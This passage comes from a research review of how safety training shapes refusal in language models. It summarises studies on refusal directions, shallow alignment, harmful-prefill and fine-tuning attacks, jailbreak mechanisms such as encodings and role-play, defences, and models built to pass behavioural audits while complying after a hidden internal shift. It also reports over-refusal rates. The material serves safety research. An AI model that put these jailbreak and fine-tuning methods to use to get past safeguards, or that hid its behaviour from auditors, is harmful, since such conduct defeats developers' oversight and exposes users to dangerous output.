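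Models also represent harmfulness along more than one direction. *Death by a Thousand Directions* (2025) trained probes for many kinds of harm in Llama 3.1 8B and found a space of directions, one of them dominant. Steering the model along the dominant direction nearly eliminated harmful replies on a set of jailbreaks and made the model slightly less useful. Zhao and colleagues report that the harmfulness direction varies between categories of risk, while the refusal direction is more consistent. This would explain how one signal can control refusal for topics as different as fraud and explosives, even if the model represents their harmfulness differently.

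These results complicate premise 3 but don't refute it, because a dominant direction is still a weak point. The smaller directions may be weak points too. Pan and colleagues found that rewording a harmful request to avoid activating some of them could reduce refusal, even after the extra safety training.

### Whether safety has a part of the model to itself

If safety occupied its own part of a model, developers could protect that part while customers fine-tuned the rest. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested whether safety has its own subspace in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights. A subspace is the set of all points that can be reached by combining certain directions, just as combining two directions along a floor can reach any point on it. Three of their four experiments examined the weights.

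Ponkshe and colleagues first identified the directions in which alignment or safety training had moved a model's weights the most. They then fine-tuned the model further, either on mathematics problems or on harmful instructions. Both kinds of training moved the weights along these directions in similar ways, although they should have differed if the directions were specific to safety. Changes along these directions had more effect than equally large changes along random ones, but they increased both mathematical skill and harmfulness. The researchers conclude that the model is generally sensitive to training along these directions.

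In the second experiment, the researchers mixed harmful examples into the mathematics data, as a careless or malicious customer might, and then removed the part of the resulting change that lay along the supposed safety directions. This reduced both harmfulness and mathematical accuracy. Removing random directions reduced harmfulness at a similar rate and lowered accuracy less. The third experiment compared the weight changes produced by useful, harmful and safety training. The changes from harmful and safety training were never the pair that overlapped most, and were sometimes the pair that overlapped least, though one might expect the two kinds of training to work on the same directions in opposite senses.

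In the fourth experiment, harmful and helpful prompts produced activations that occupied overlapping regions. This can be consistent with the studies that separate the two kinds of request along one direction, because Ponkshe and colleagues measure how much two subspaces have in common, with every direction counting equally. If harmful and helpful prompts each occupied 100 directions and shared 99, the overlap would be 0.99, but the one remaining direction could still separate them perfectly. Two sets of activations can also lie in the same subspace and have different averages.

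So the study is strong evidence against defences that rely on protecting a safety region in the weights, at least a linear one. It is much weaker evidence against the existence of a refusal signal. It is still possible that an attacker can find one signal that switches refusal off, while the developer can find no region to protect that would preserve refusal during further training.

### How the training method changes refusal

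Most of this research examines finished chat models, so it can't show whether a concentrated refusal signal is inevitable or a result of how developers trained them. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three base models, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B, to refuse by three methods:

- SFT on 16,000 ordinary instructions and 4,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a collection of safety examples.
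- Reasoning-augmented SFT (Ra-SFT), in which the training replies first reason about whether the request is safe. GPT-4o wrote the reasoning.
- Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), which trains on a preferred and a rejected reply to each prompt and, unlike DPO, doesn't compare the model with an earlier copy of itself.

They tested the resulting models on 2,000 jailbreak prompts from the WildJailbreak collection and on 420 StrongREJECT prompts, which cover direct requests and six simple kinds of attack. Another language model, Llama Guard 3, judged whether each reply was harmful. They also measured over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses, on 250 XSTest prompts that only sound dangerous. The table gives all three rates in percent, and lower is better.

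| Model and training | WildJailbreak success | StrongREJECT success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, base | 55.5 | 65.5 | 6.0 |
| Llama, SFT | 47.8 | 34.3 | 59.6 |
| Llama, Ra-SFT | 45.3 | 6.7 | 42.8 |
| Llama, ORPO | 21.8 | 1.2 | 34.4 |
| Gemma, base | 59.1 | 72.1 | 0.4 |
| Gemma, SFT | 44.2 | 31.0 | 36.0 |
| Gemma, Ra-SFT | 38.6 | 7.9 | 0.8 |
| Gemma, ORPO | 3.4 | 0.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen, base | 51.2 | 33.3 | 17.2 |
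| Qwen, SFT | 35.3 | 7.4 | 62.4 |
| Qwen, Ra-SFT | 36.6 | 4.3 | 24.0 |
| Qwen, ORPO | 18.8 | 3.8 | 32.0 |

ORPO gave the strongest protection. In Gemma it cut StrongREJECT attack success from the base model's 72.1 percent to zero, but the trained model refused 31.6 percent of the harmless requests. Plain SFT was worse on both counts. On these measures, Gemma with Ra-SFT looks like the best compromise, with 7.9 percent attack success and hardly any over-refusal, but 38.6 percent of the WildJailbreak attacks still worked.

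Some of ORPO's advantage may come from its data, because it needs pairs of replies and so used a different training set, with 11,179 prompts. The measured rate of over-refusal also depends heavily on the judge. The researchers counted stock refusal phrases and got a rate of 36.0 percent for Gemma after SFT, while Llama Guard gave a rate of zero. They prefer the phrase count with good reason, since Llama Guard detects harmful content and a refusal of a harmless request contains none.

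Each method produced its own refusal direction inside the models. In all three models, the directions after SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the one after Ra-SFT. In Llama and Qwen, the refusal signal peaked in the middle or later layers after SFT and ORPO, but grew gradually through the network after Ra-SFT. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem also swapped activations between harmful and harmless prompts to find which parts of the models affected refusal. In Llama after SFT, a single attention head (one of the parallel units in a layer's attention part) had the largest effect, and it worked against refusal. In Gemma after SFT or ORPO, the effect was spread almost evenly over all the parts they tested. Both of these Gemma models refused about a third of the harmless requests, and the researchers suggest the even spread is the reason.

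They then tried to correct the models' behaviour by shifting activations along the refusal direction while the models answered. In Gemma after Ra-SFT, strengthening refusal lowered WildJailbreak success by 18.8 percentage points when they shifted the layers where the refusal signal was strongest, but by only 5.8 points when they shifted the layers with the most direct effect on the reply. Gemma's accuracy on a test of general knowledge stayed stable, but in Llama after SFT, a moderate shift cut accuracy from 35.5 to 16.5 percent and a stronger one cut it to zero. In the ORPO version of Gemma, which refused too much, weakening the signal reduced over-refusal only from 31.2 to 20.4 percent. Changing a single attention head failed to correct the behaviour in every model where they tried it.

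Nguyen, Dras and Naseem sum this up as a trilemma. Developers want to distribute refusal over many parts of the model, strengthen it without losing capability, and be able to correct it with small edits, but none of the three methods achieved all of these at once. ORPO distributed refusal in Gemma but made it excessive and hard to correct. Ra-SFT made refusal in Gemma easier to correct, but refusal depended on a few parts, and the model had to write out its reasoning before answering, so each reply takes more computation. Ra-SFT also scored 40 to 44 percent on the knowledge test, compared with 53 to 55 percent for SFT.

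The trilemma is a pattern in nine trained models, and nobody has proved that it must hold. The models all had 8 or 9 billion weights, and the study left out reinforcement learning and any combination of reasoning with preference training. Part of the trade-off is still plausible on general grounds, because if a developer can repair over-refusal with a small edit, an attacker with the weights can probably weaken refusal with a similar one. The results also count against the strong form of premise 3, since they show that how concentrated refusal is depends on the training method and the model.

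### Models that refuse alike and differ inside

Two models can refuse the same requests even if one of them is much closer to complying. In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) took three small safety-trained models and trained a copy of each to keep refusing in normal use but comply when a small, known shift was added to its activations. They call these copies dissociated models.

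Ordinary tests did not expose the copies. They refused direct harmful requests at least as often as the originals and remained about as useful. Jailbreaks worked better on the Llama copy than on its original but worse on the Gemma copy, so jailbreak success did not consistently distinguish copies from originals. A probe was trained on the original model's activations during replies to tell refusals from compliance. It was almost perfectly accurate on both the original and its copy, and its scores for the two were nearly identical.

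Jiang and colleagues then searched for a small shift in the activations that would make the model comply, without using the direction they had trained into it. In another test, they fine-tuned the models on harmful examples and counted the training steps before a model complied with 80 percent of harmful requests.

| Test | Gemma 2 2B, original / copy | Llama 3.2 3B, original / copy | Qwen 2.5 3B, original / copy |
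|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests fulfilled | 0% / 0% | 2% / 0% | 13% / 5% |
| Requests fulfilled after a small internal shift | 3% / 54% | 9% / 86% | 48% / 82% |
| Fine-tuning steps to 80% compliance | 10 / 5 | 16.7 / 5 | 25 / 5 |

Random shifts of the same size never raised compliance above 12 percent, so the copies were not simply fragile to any change. They also stopped refusing sooner when the harmful training examples came from a collection that was not used to build them. When the researchers inserted a copy's activations into the original model and had the original write the reply, harmful compliance rose from 2 to 55 percent for Llama. Safety training had evidently not removed the original model's ability to write such replies, although the inserted activations may have supplied some of the content.

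Jiang and colleagues conclude that auditors must intervene on a model and not only observe it. Their own measurements suggest that a probe might have found the difference between the copies and the safe model if it had been applied to the last token of the prompt instead of to the reply. At that token, the copies' activations resembled those of an openly harmful model through the middle layers, and moved back towards the safe model's only near the output. But to know where to apply the probe, the researchers needed a harmful version of the same model for comparison, which an auditor would have to create by fine-tuning.

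Liu's *Behavior-Only Deployment Certification Requires Bridge Assumptions* extends to AI agents a point that *Hair-Trigger Alignment* made about prompting. An unsafe model can behave like a safe one in every situation the tests cover and differently in others. Jiang and colleagues give a concrete case in which the untested situation is a change inside the model.

The researchers showed with their constructed models that the gap can exist, but they don't claim that normal training produces it. They ran the same kind of audit on five released models with 7 to 9 billion weights, one of which had already lost its safety training. None of the four aligned models showed a gap as large as those in the constructed models. Qwen 2.5 7B came closest, complying with 16 of 60 harmful requests after a small shift along the harmful direction and with 8 after a small shift in a random direction. None of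 the interventions had an effect on a version of Llama 3 whose developers had specifically hardened its internal representations.

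## Why safety training acts mainly on the first words of a reply

Safety-trained models tend to begin their refusals with the same few words. Given 330 harmful requests, Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1 percent of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the chat version of Gemma 7B began 96.7 percent with "I am unable". *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports these figures and argues that much of a model's safety depends on such openings. It calls safety alignment shallow if training has changed the base model's probabilities mainly over the first few tokens of a reply. Such a model refuses reliably when its reply starts in the usual way, but has learned little about what to do when it starts differently. This would be another form of premise 3, with a restraint that covers only the beginning of a reply.

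### Measuring depth token by token

Qi and colleagues measure depth with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far one set of probabilities departs from another. Suppose both the aligned model and its base model have read a request x and the first t − 1 tokens of a reply, written y₍<t₎. Each model now gives a probability to every possible next token v. The divergence at position t is

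D(t) = Σᵥ P_aligned(v | x, y₍<t₎) × log [P_aligned(v | x, y₍<t₎) / P_base(v | x, y₍<t₎)].

It is zero if the two models agree exactly, and it grows as they move apart.

As a toy example, suppose a reply to a harmful request can open with only two tokens, "Sure" and "Sorry". The base model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the aligned model 0.01 and 0.99. With natural logarithms, the divergence at the first position is

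0.99 × ln(0.99 / 0.1) + 0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.9) ≈ 2.22.

Suppose the reply has begun with "Sure", and the next token either continues towards a harmful answer or begins a refusal. The base model continues with probability 0.95 and the aligned model with probability 0.94, so the divergence at the second position is only about 0.001. Training has cut the chance of a harmful reply from 0.9 × 0.95, or about 86 percent, to 0.01 × 0.94, or just under 1 percent. But if someone else supplies "Sure", the aligned model continues harmfully 94 percent of the time.

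Qi and colleagues obtained harmful answers to the 330 requests from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that had lost its safeguards. They then measured how much the aligned and base versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B diverged at each token position in those answers. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than over later ones.

This result is ambiguous on its own. Two models with the same pretraining may agree more as a text goes on simply because the text so far leaves fewer sensible continuations. Qi and colleagues cite earlier work that found a similar decline in contexts unrelated to safety. Experiments that change the opening of a reply and observe what follows provide stronger evidence.

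### What happens when the opening changes

In one experiment, Qi and colleagues made base models begin their replies with a refusal phrase. Without it, the Llama 2 7B base model gave harmful replies to 68.6 percent of the requests. The rate fell to 14.4 percent with "I apologize" and to 2.1 percent with "I apologize, but I cannot". For the Gemma base model, the same two phrases lowered the rate from 85.4 percent to 14.1 and 1.0 percent. The base models had presumably learned from ordinary text that people who begin by declining rarely go on to help. Developers could therefore make a model look safe by teaching it only to begin with a refusal.

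Qi and colleagues ran the reverse experiment to test whether aligned models rely on this shortcut. They started the models' replies with the first tokens of harmful answers and let the models continue. The rate of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50 percent. For Llama 2 7B Chat, it was 42.1 percent after five harmful tokens and 57.0 percent after forty. They counted a reply as harmful only if GPT-4 gave it the highest of five harmfulness scores, so some of the remaining 43 percent may have been harmful to a lesser degree. Still, the model often stopped short of a fully harmful answer even after forty harmful tokens, which suggests that its training had some effect beyond the opening.

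Anyone who runs an open-weight model can choose the first words of its replies, and some commercial services have offered this as a feature. The weakness extends beyond models from 2023 and 2024. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) reports that this method could produce harmful replies from all 50 open-weight models tested, including many recent ones.

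In a third experiment, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. Attack success rose from 1.5 percent to 22.4 percent after two training steps, 76.4 percent after four and 87.9 percent after six. The aligned model had given the openings of these answers very low probabilities, so its loss was highest on the first tokens, and those tokens produced the largest changes to the weights. The model's probabilities also changed most at the first few positions. If safety training mainly affects the opening of a reply, a few steps that change the opening can undo most of that training.

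Harmless data had a smaller effect of the same kind. When the researchers trained the model to write database queries, attack success reached 13.6 percent after ten steps and only 14.9 percent after more than 600. They suggest that this happens because the new examples differ in style from the model's usual replies. The chat model is likely to open a helpful reply with a phrase such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the new examples begin directly with the answer. Training on them produces large changes at the first positions, which may also disturb the refusal openings.

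### Why training stops at the opening

Qi and colleagues attribute the shortcut to a gap in safety training, which doesn't teach the model what to do after it has started to comply. People write the example replies for SFT, and nobody naturally writes one that starts giving harmful instructions and then refuses. Reinforcement learning scores only the model's own replies, and once the model consistently opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening for training to penalize.

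Developers train on every token of a refusal, yet the later tokens seem to change the model much less than the first ones. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the base model's existing ability to continue a refusal well once it has begun, which leaves little to learn from the later tokens.

The size of the effect follows from the standard training loss. When the model gives the correct next token a probability p, training pushes that token's score up in proportion to 1 − p. If the base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.02, the push is 0.98. If it gives a later word a probability of 0.98, the push is only 0.02. Lyu and colleagues turn this into a theorem, which covers both SFT and DPO. They assume that beyond some position the base model gives every correct next token a probability above 1 − ε.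 At the start of training, the gradient of the model's next-token probabilities (how strongly they respond to a change in the weights) is then smaller than

C × √(2ε),

where C limits how strongly the weights can affect the token scores. As ε approaches zero, the later tokens stop contributing to training.

Real models meet this assumption only loosely. On 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, Lyu and colleagues found that the base models' probability for the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, but only to around 0.5. With ε = 0.5 the bound equals C, which is no restriction. The measurements therefore support the weaker claim that models learn less from later tokens than from early ones, and the theorem describes the extreme case.

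*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) attributes this pattern to next-token training. Early tokens become part of the context for every later prediction, so the weights that shape them receive a training signal from many positions. A later token contributes mainly to its own prediction, and its signal is diluted by the longer context it passes through. On this account, safety training is incomplete because it begins to change the model's preferences across the whole reply, but the signal is too weak to finish the change at later positions.

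Bach and colleagues look for incomplete training by counting "base-favored" tokens, those to which the base model assigns a higher probability than the aligned model does. In Llama 3 models, they counted about 45 of these at the first positions of replies to harmful requests and about 35 after the fifteenth, compared with 30 and 25 for harmless requests. Most were punctuation, formatting and common words. The count is a questionable sign of incomplete training, because when any two models' predictions differ, each gives some tokens a higher probability than the other does. The count was also highest at the start of the reply, where training had changed the model most.

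Their intervention is more informative. While Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was writing, they lowered the scores of tokens the base model favored, in proportion to the gap between the two models. This cut the success rate of attacks that supplied the first four tokens of a reply from 47.5 percent to 0.2 percent, and hardly changed most measures of ability. Pushing the model further from its base at every position therefore protects it, though the result doesn't explain why ordinary training fails to do so.

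Bach and colleagues also built the correction into training, which helped some models more than others. With longer harmful openings, attack success fell from 23.0 to 0.5 percent for Llama 2 7B Chat, from 90.1 to 14.8 percent for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and from 85.9 to 44.3 percent for Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct.

The two accounts differ on how hard it should be to train a model to refuse in the middle of a harmful reply. It should be difficult if position itself weakens the training signal, but easy if the signal depends on surprise, as Lyu and colleagues argue, because a base model doesn't expect a refusal at that point. The first remedy Qi and colleagues tried fits the second prediction better.

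### Training on replies that turn back

This remedy uses what Qi and colleagues call safety recovery examples. Each consists of a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. The model reads the request and the first k tokens of the harmful answer, and training raises the probability that it refuses from there. The training minimizes

α × E[−log P(r | x, h₍≤k₎)] + (1 − α) × E[−log P(y′ | x′)],

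where E stands for an average over the examples. The second term uses harmless requests x′ with the model's own earlier replies y′, to keep its ordinary behaviour unchanged. Half the time k is zero, which gives a normal refusal, and otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100. The researchers set α to 0.2 and used only 256 harmful requests. They applied the method to Llama 2 7B Chat after its normal safety training, because they had no access to the developer's original data and procedure.

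The divergence from the base model rose at later positions, as intended. The table shows attack success on the 330 requests, in percent.

| Attack | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful opening of 5 tokens | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| Harmful opening of 40 tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Automatically optimized addition to the prompt (GCG) | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| Repeated sampling with varied randomness | 54.9 | 11.3 |
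| Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples | 88.9 | 55.2 |
| Fine-tuning on harmless dialogue summaries | 23.4 | 2.1 |

The model remained about as useful, winning 49.5 percent of comparisons with an older OpenAI model, down from 51.8 percent. The improvement was greatest for harmful openings, which closely resembled the training examples. Deliberately harmful fine-tuning still succeeded more than half the time.

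Later tests found the same pattern in other models. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, trained four models on recovery examples. Starting a reply with harmful text then succeeded at most 3.0 percent of the time, but other attacks often still worked. On Llama 3 8B, GCG succeeded for 50.0 percent of requests, and an attack that presents the request as a programming task succeeded for 46.7 percent. Removing the refusal direction from the model's activations worked 77.7 percent of the time. Recovery training had taught the model to refuse at more positions in a reply, but its refusals still depended on that direction.

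The added depth also has limits. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested a version of Gemma 2 9B that had received recovery training. After a harmful opening of 500 tokens, it refused in 47 to 61 percent of cases, depending on the set of requests. The original model almost never refused at this point, but the retrained model did much better at shallower depths. Fifty steps of fine-tuning on ordinary instructions cut its refusal rate after 100 harmful tokens from 90 to 10 percent. Recovery training gave no protection against AutoDAN, an automated method for rewriting prompts, which succeeded in 94 percent of cases, compared with 92 percent for the original model.

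Zhang and colleagues also found that the models could still recognize harm deep into a reply. Pausing a model partway through and inserting the formatting markers that normally introduce the assistant's turn was often enough to make it refuse. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025, refused less than 25 percent of the time after 100 harmful tokens. With the markers inserted, it refused over 95 percent of the time, even after 500 tokens. In open models, a linear probe on the activations at these markers separated harmful from harmless replies with over 99.5 percent accuracy, while probes on the reply's own last token did consistently worse. Late in a reply, models therefore seem to fail mainly at turning recognition into refusal, which matches what Zhao and colleagues found for requests. Like Latent Guard, checks at these markers help only where a provider runs the model.

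Other training methods may reach further into a reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a method that trains in stages, and measures how much less likely harmful tokens become than in the unaligned model. Over positions 20 to 100, the average difference in log probability was 3.3 with the baseline training and 9.0 with the staged training. If these are natural logarithms, harmful tokens were about 27 times less likely after the baseline training and about 8,100 times less likely after the staged training. Even the baseline training therefore had a considerable effect well past the opening.

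### Protecting the first tokens during fine-tuning

The second remedy accepts that safety is concentrated in the opening and tries to protect it there. Qi and colleagues designed it for companies that let customers fine-tune their models. It replaces the usual training loss with

−Σₜ (2/βₜ) × log σ(βₜ × log [P_new(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎) / P_aligned(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎)]),

where P_new is the model in training, P_aligned is a fixed copy of the original, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The number βₜ sets how firmly the loss holds the model to its original probabilities at position t.

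The effect is easier to see in the gradient. It equals the ordinary gradient for each token multiplied by a weight,

wₜ = 2σ(βₜ × log [P_aligned / P_new]).

At the start of training the two models are identical, so the logarithm is zero and the weight is 1. If training then makes a token ten times as likely as it was originally, the weight falls to about 0.02 with βₜ = 2, and further training on that token nearly stops. With βₜ = 0.1, the weight is still about 0.89. The researchers used 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest, so the model could learn a new task almost freely after the fifth token of a reply.

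With this method, attack success after fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples was 4.6 percent for Llama 2 7B Chat, compared with 88.9 percent under ordinary training. For Gemma, it was 1.9 percent instead of 81.6. The method also worked against training data that taught the models to misbehave only when a secret phrase appeared, though less completely in Llama, where attack success fell from 90.9 to 10.9 percent. Customers could still teach the models new tasks. Scores on summaries and database queries were within two points of those from ordinary training, but Llama's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 37.4 percent instead of 41.7.

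Qi and colleagues also varied the settings to check whether protecting the opening was what mattered. With the weak constraint of 0.1 at every position, the attack using harmful examples succeeded 86.2 percent of the time. Applying the strong constraint of 2 everywhere reduced this to 0.5 percent, but accuracy on the mathematics problems fell to 2.1 percent. The result also depended on raising the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps. Without that gradual increase, the attack succeeded 29.1 percent of the time, because the constraint has no effect until the model has begun to change.

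The method did much worse in a later comparison. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned newer models on 4,500 ordinary examples mixed with 500 harmful ones. For Llama 3.1 8B trained on GSM8K, attack success on the StrongREJECT requests was 61.3 percent with the constrained loss and 81.5 percent with ordinary training. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the constrained loss lowered attack success from 71.3 to 10.9 percent, but the training did not improve the model's accuracy, which was 56.0 percent, compared with 56.6 before fine-tuning and 81.7 after ordinary fine-tuning. Attacks on the same model succeeded 80.0 percent of the time on HarmBench, a different set of harmful requests. Wang and colleagues were testing the method as a rival to their own, and its sensitivity to settings may explain part of the gap.

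Their own method constrains particular words instead of positions. They chose the 50 tokens whose probability safety training had raised most on average, including "I", "cannot" and "but", and kept those probabilities close to their original values throughout the reply. Attack success on StrongREJECT was 1.0 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and 9.3 percent for Qwen, and both models learned the mathematics about as well as under ordinary training. On HarmBench, 29.5 percent of attacks on Qwen still succeeded. Constraining so few words can preserve most refusals, which suggests that safety training may act on a small set of words as well as a small range of positions.

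### Whether reasoning models still show the pattern

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, which could give them time to recover from a bad start. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) tested this in four open models from the Qwen, Olmo, Phi and GPT-OSS families. A linear probe trained on the activations at the first token of the thinking predicted whether the model would eventually refuse, with an AUC between 0.84 and 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing. The word the model wrote there was a poor predictor, so the information was in the activations.

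Ri and colleagues then cut the thinking off at various points and had the model continue from each point several times. After the first 20 percent of the thinking, the outcomes varied about as little as they would if 95 of 100 continuations agreed. About 74 percent of the passages in which a model seemed to change its mind came when the outcome was already nearly fixed. Turning thinking on left the usual verdict unchanged for 70 to 97 percent of requests, and no model became better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

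Ri and colleagues acknowledge that an early decision is not necessarily a bad one, since many requests are easy to judge. Early decision also differs from shallow alignment in the original sense, because Ri and colleagues measured when the outcome becomes predictable, whereas Qi and colleagues measured where training had changed the model. In both cases, though, the later tokens mostly continue what the early ones began.

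In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared models that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs with ordinary chat models from the same families. While reading a harmful request, the reasoning models partly shared the chat models' refusal signal, but it dropped sharply at the first token they wrote, usually a word such as "Okay" or "Alright". Making the models start with a single safety-related word instead cut harmful replies on StrongREJECT from 37.4 to 4.5 percent in the 8-billion-weight model and from 49.2 to 20.1 percent in the 7-billion-weight model. Longer safety phrases were not reliably better. Providers can therefore use the same dependence on the opening that attackers exploit, though a version of this defence with a specially trained token protected less well against jailbreaks than against direct requests.

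Some developers try to change the point at which a model makes its safety decision. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports that the reasoning models it studied became less safe only when their chain of thought was switched on, and proposes training them to decide before it starts. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that assesses a request, commits to a decision and then replies. The effect of training is spread over the assessment and peaks near the decision, whereas in an ordinary aligned model it appears in the first few tokens. The effect gradually disappears after the decision, and overwriting the decision can still make the reply safer or more harmful. This design gives the model more text to base its judgement on, but an attacker who controls what the model has written so far can still target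 the decision. In tests by Struppek and colleagues, some reasoning models resisted generic harmful openings better than other models did, but openings tailored to the particular model still worked.

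## What jailbreaks show about what remains inside

An attacker can supply the opening of a reply only with some control over how the model runs. Most users of a hosted chatbot can only write prompts, but prompts alone have often brought back behaviour that developers trained the model to avoid. A prompt does not change the model's weights, so if a model answers a disguised request with correct, detailed instructions that were not in the prompt, it must have been able to produce them before the attack. A successful jailbreak is therefore good evidence that safety training left knowledge in place. It may also be evidence of harmful values, depending on why the prompt worked.

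### Two ways for safety training to fail

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons why jailbreaks work. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these objectives conflict. The second is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers many more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a harmful request in a form it never learned to refuse.

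Suppose developers train a chatbot not to reveal the endings of detective novels. One user asks for a summary with exactly one sentence for every chapter. The chatbot's training to follow instructions favours covering every chapter, while its training against spoilers favours stopping early, and it may do either. Another user asks for the ending in Welsh. The chatbot learned Welsh in pretraining, but if it practised withholding endings only in English, it may answer.

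Wei and colleagues tested these ideas on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, two leading models of early 2023, with 32 harmful requests based on the developers' own safety tests. Without any attack, GPT-4 fulfilled 3 percent of the requests and Claude fulfilled none. The most effective attacks combined several techniques and succeeded on 94 percent of requests for GPT-4 and 84 percent for Claude. At least one attack worked for every request on each model. These rates probably overstate the danger, because the researchers counted any on-topic reply as a success without grading its accuracy or usefulness.

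Some of the comparisons support the proposed causes more directly. One attack, which used instructions that conflicted with refusing, succeeded on 25 percent of the requests for GPT-4, and on none when the researchers reversed the instructions. Another attack put the requests into a standard computer encoding. GPT-4 could often read these, an ability its safety training didn't cover, and fulfilled 34 percent of them. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo fulfilled only 3 percent, mostly because it couldn't understand them.

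Wei and colleagues conclude that larger models alone will not solve either problem. Safety training often penalizes a model for moving too far from its base model, so the objective includes a compromise with pretraining. Each new ability also gives attackers another way to phrase a request. Wei and colleagues call for "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect, and suggest that developers may have to make human values part of training from pretraining onwards.

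Safety training can also fail to carry over when nobody disguises the request. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) compared models' activations on harmful requests with and without access to software tools. In four of five models, the average activation along the refusal direction fell when tools were available. This drop explains only part of the failure, because removing the direction entirely made two of those four models refuse more often.

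Neither cause requires a model that wants to do harm. The aims that compete with safety are predicting text and following instructions, and developers want the model to do both in almost every other conversation.

### Evidence of competition inside the model

Wei and colleagues had no access to the weights of the models they tested, so they could only infer the causes from behaviour. In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for competing objectives inside two open models. They used a jailbreak that exploits a model's tendency to continue a text, and switched off individual attention heads to see how the jailbreak's success rate changed. If the rate rose, they called the head a safety head, and if it fell, a continuation head.

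The researchers next amplified the heads instead. In Llama 2 7B Chat, the jailbreak normally succeeded on 16.0 percent of one set of requests. Making three safety heads five times as strong lowered this to 4.4 percent, and doing the same to three continuation heads raised it to 64.2 percent. The opposite effects are unsurprising, since the researchers had sorted the heads by their effect on the attack. The more informative findings are that so few heads had such large effects and that the same pattern appeared on two other sets of requests. But the test replies were at most 32 tokens long, so the experiment shows more about whether a model starts to comply than about what it writes afterward.

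Jailbreaks that supply the opening of a reply may exploit a general tendency to continue text, not one specific to harmful text. Kwon (2026) tested this in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, using a small base model with no safety training. When Kwon blocked attention from the early part of the reply to the supplied opening, the share of harmful continuations fell from 64 to 25 percent. Blocking the same amount of attention elsewhere left it at 64 percent. The opening evidently works on a base model too, by ordinary text continuation. Kwon found only a small additional effect specific to safety-trained models.

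### Whether the model still recognizes harm

Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks lower a model's refusal signal but leave much of its harmfulness signal. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, traced where the signal weakens. For each harmful request, they wrote a harmless one with the same topic and form, then put both into the same role-play setting. The role-play lowered the four models' average refusal rates on harmful requests, which had ranged from 41.0 to 99.4 percent, to 10.4 percent or less.

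They measured the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests, first without role-play (**r**) and then with it (**d**). The score

ρ = (**d** · **r**) / (**r** · **r**)

expresses how much of the original difference remains. In a toy model with **r** = (4, 0) and **d** = (3, 1), the score is 12/16 = 0.75. If **d** is instead (0.4, 2), the score is only 0.1, even though harmful and harmless requests still differ along the second activation.

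When role-play led a model to stop refusing, the score in the later layers was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the formatting tokens just before the reply. When the model still refused, the score at those tokens was 0.26 to 0.30. The models' activations reflected the harmful request, but little of that signal reached the point where the reply begins.

Chowdhury and colleagues then added the missing difference back to the activations, and at the best settings the model refused every time. This result is exploratory because they calculated the difference and tested it on the same requests. In a related experiment on separate requests, they reversed the average effect of one part of the role-play. Harmful replies became rarer, but refusals of harmless requests rose by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. More refusals therefore don't necessarily mean that an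 edit has restored a model's ability to tell which requests to refuse.

Other disguises affect how well the model recognizes that a request is harmful. In *Align in Depth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied the same jailbreak techniques to harmful requests and to harmless rewrites of them, then trained linear probes on the activations of Llama 3 8B Instruct to tell the two apart. The probes were nearly perfect on plain requests and about 80 percent accurate on disguised ones, where guessing would give 50 percent. The researchers trained each probe on only a tenth of the examples, so a better-trained probe might be more accurate.

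Zhang, Liu and colleagues also trained probes at successive points in the replies. The probes became less accurate after harmful content appeared, even though one would expect harm to become easier to detect as a reply becomes more explicit. They conclude that the model increasingly fails to distinguish harmful text from harmless text as it writes.

*HARC* reports nearly the opposite. It measured the harmfulness and refusal signals in Llama 3.1 8B just before the reply and again during the first 32 tokens of the reply, and found that each of three kinds of jailbreak left a different pattern.

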